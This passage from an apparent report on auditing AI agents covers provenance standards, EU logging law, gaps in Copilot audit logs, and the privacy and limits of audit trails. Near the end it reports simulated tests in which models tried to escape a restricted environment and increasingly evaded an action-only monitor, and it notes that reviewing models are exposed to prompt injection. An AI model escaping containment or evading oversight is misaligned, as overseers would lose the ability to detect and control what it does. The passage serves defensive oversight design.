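The test used faults chosen at the points the format was designed to record, so the format's high scores are unsurprising. Removing fields gave a more useful result. Without the links between each item and its sources, the cause could be identified for only 48.3 percent of the faults. None of the faults involved an agent inferring a protected fact from data it was allowed to read.

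The World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, PROV, represents origins better. It describes things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or programs responsible. It can show that a note came from nine travel rows, or that one agent acted on behalf of another, which was acting for Amara. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension, adds prompts, model calls and tools. Both supply a vocabulary, but the organisation still has to capture the events.

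Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but for most systems the article doesn't specify which fields they must contain. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires a record of when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An agent that evaluates employees would probably count as high-risk, but one that finds free slots in a calendar probably wouldn't.

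The Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police and prosecutors, is closer to what an auditor of inferences needs. Its Article 25 requires automated systems to log at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the logs must make it possible to establish the reason, date and time and, as far as possible, who looked at the data and who received it.

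The word "combination" matters because an agent infers a protected fact by combining permitted answers. An agent that loads a suspect's phone records and a list of hospital visits into one context is arguably combining them. But lawmakers wrote the directive in 2016 with conventional databases in mind, and the article doesn't require a log of what anyone concluded from the combination.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, finds that systems often record sources or tool calls but rarely link them to individual claims, saved memories and other agents. None of the benchmarks it lists tests all of these links.

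### Gaps in commercial logs

Even a well-designed record is unreliable if the software sometimes fails to write it. Until Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could accidentally leave file accesses out of its audit log during normal use. Pistachio, the security company that publicised the fault, warned that any organisation that had used Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log. Heise reported that another researcher had described errors in the same kind of logging at a conference a year earlier. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* says that Microsoft reportedly classed the fault as "important".

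A similar problem affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs found that for at least four weeks in August and September 2025, Copilot Studio didn't log certain changes to how agents were shared, authenticated, logged and published. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but two of the four types of event later began to go missing from the logs again.

Hashes and signatures can't reveal such gaps, because they protect only records that exist. As with the FBI's participants filter, an auditor has to test the software as well as read the log. The auditor can run a harmless test task every day and check that each step appears in the log, or compare two independent logs. If the travel database shows a query from the scheduling agent and the agent's own trail doesn't, something has gone wrong. This comparison works for document stores and memories only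 if they keep their own logs, and many don't.

### Objections to keeping so much

The audit trail would itself be a sensitive database. The sample record puts all the clues to the merger on one page, including the nine flights that the agent left out of its answer. An auditor who reads it could infer the merger, which only six people at Norhaven are supposed to know about. An index of everything that agents have concluded about each employee would be even more tempting to misuse.

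Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers and hashes in the main log and keeping the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. An ordinary hash doesn't protect short values, because someone who wanted to know Moreau's diagnosis could hash every common illness and look for a match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret number, so an outsider can't do this. The organisation can also divide control over access. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system for identifying AI agents that splits the link between an agent and its owner across two public agencies, so an investigator needs separate legal orders to both. A company could similarly require its security team and its data protection officer to open a record together.

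If Norhaven deletes the notes of a grievance meeting, they still exist until it also deletes the copy in the audit trail, but then nobody can rerun the task. A reasonable compromise is to delete the copied text after a few months and keep the keyed hashes for longer. An investigator who later finds a copy of the notes elsewhere could then check whether it is the version that the agent read.

Another objection is that no audit team could read more than a tiny fraction of the records. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million long tasks a day would produce half a terabyte of them, not counting the text of the documents. But most investigations start with a particular leak, and an investigator looking for agents that read the Turin flights can search for those rows. Ordinary software can also check fixed rules, such as requiring approval before a payroll query. In Shah and Kathrotia's test,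 such checks alone detected 91.7 percent of the planted faults.

Fixed rules won't detect that three people's flights suggest a merger. A second model could read the trail and look for such inferences, but it would share many of the first one's weaknesses. If its training was similar, it may well miss disclosures that the first one missed. It would also be exposed to prompt injection, because the trail contains text from emails and web pages. Long records are hard for automated methods too. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures by teams of agents, in which the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for a failure only 14.2 percent of the time.

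Reviewers may also catch less as agents improve. In the AI Security Institute's simulated tests, models tried to escape a restricted environment under a monitor that saw only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones did, though it still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. An agent that already has the data can make an inference without taking any action, so a reviewer that sees only actions has even less evidence of it.

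A reviewing model with access to the whole trail is also a data agent, and it can read more than any agent it checks. It might infer the merger from the sample record and mention it in a warning to the security team. Norhaven could allow the model to send only record numbers, which a person with the right permissions would then examine. It would also have to log what the model reads.
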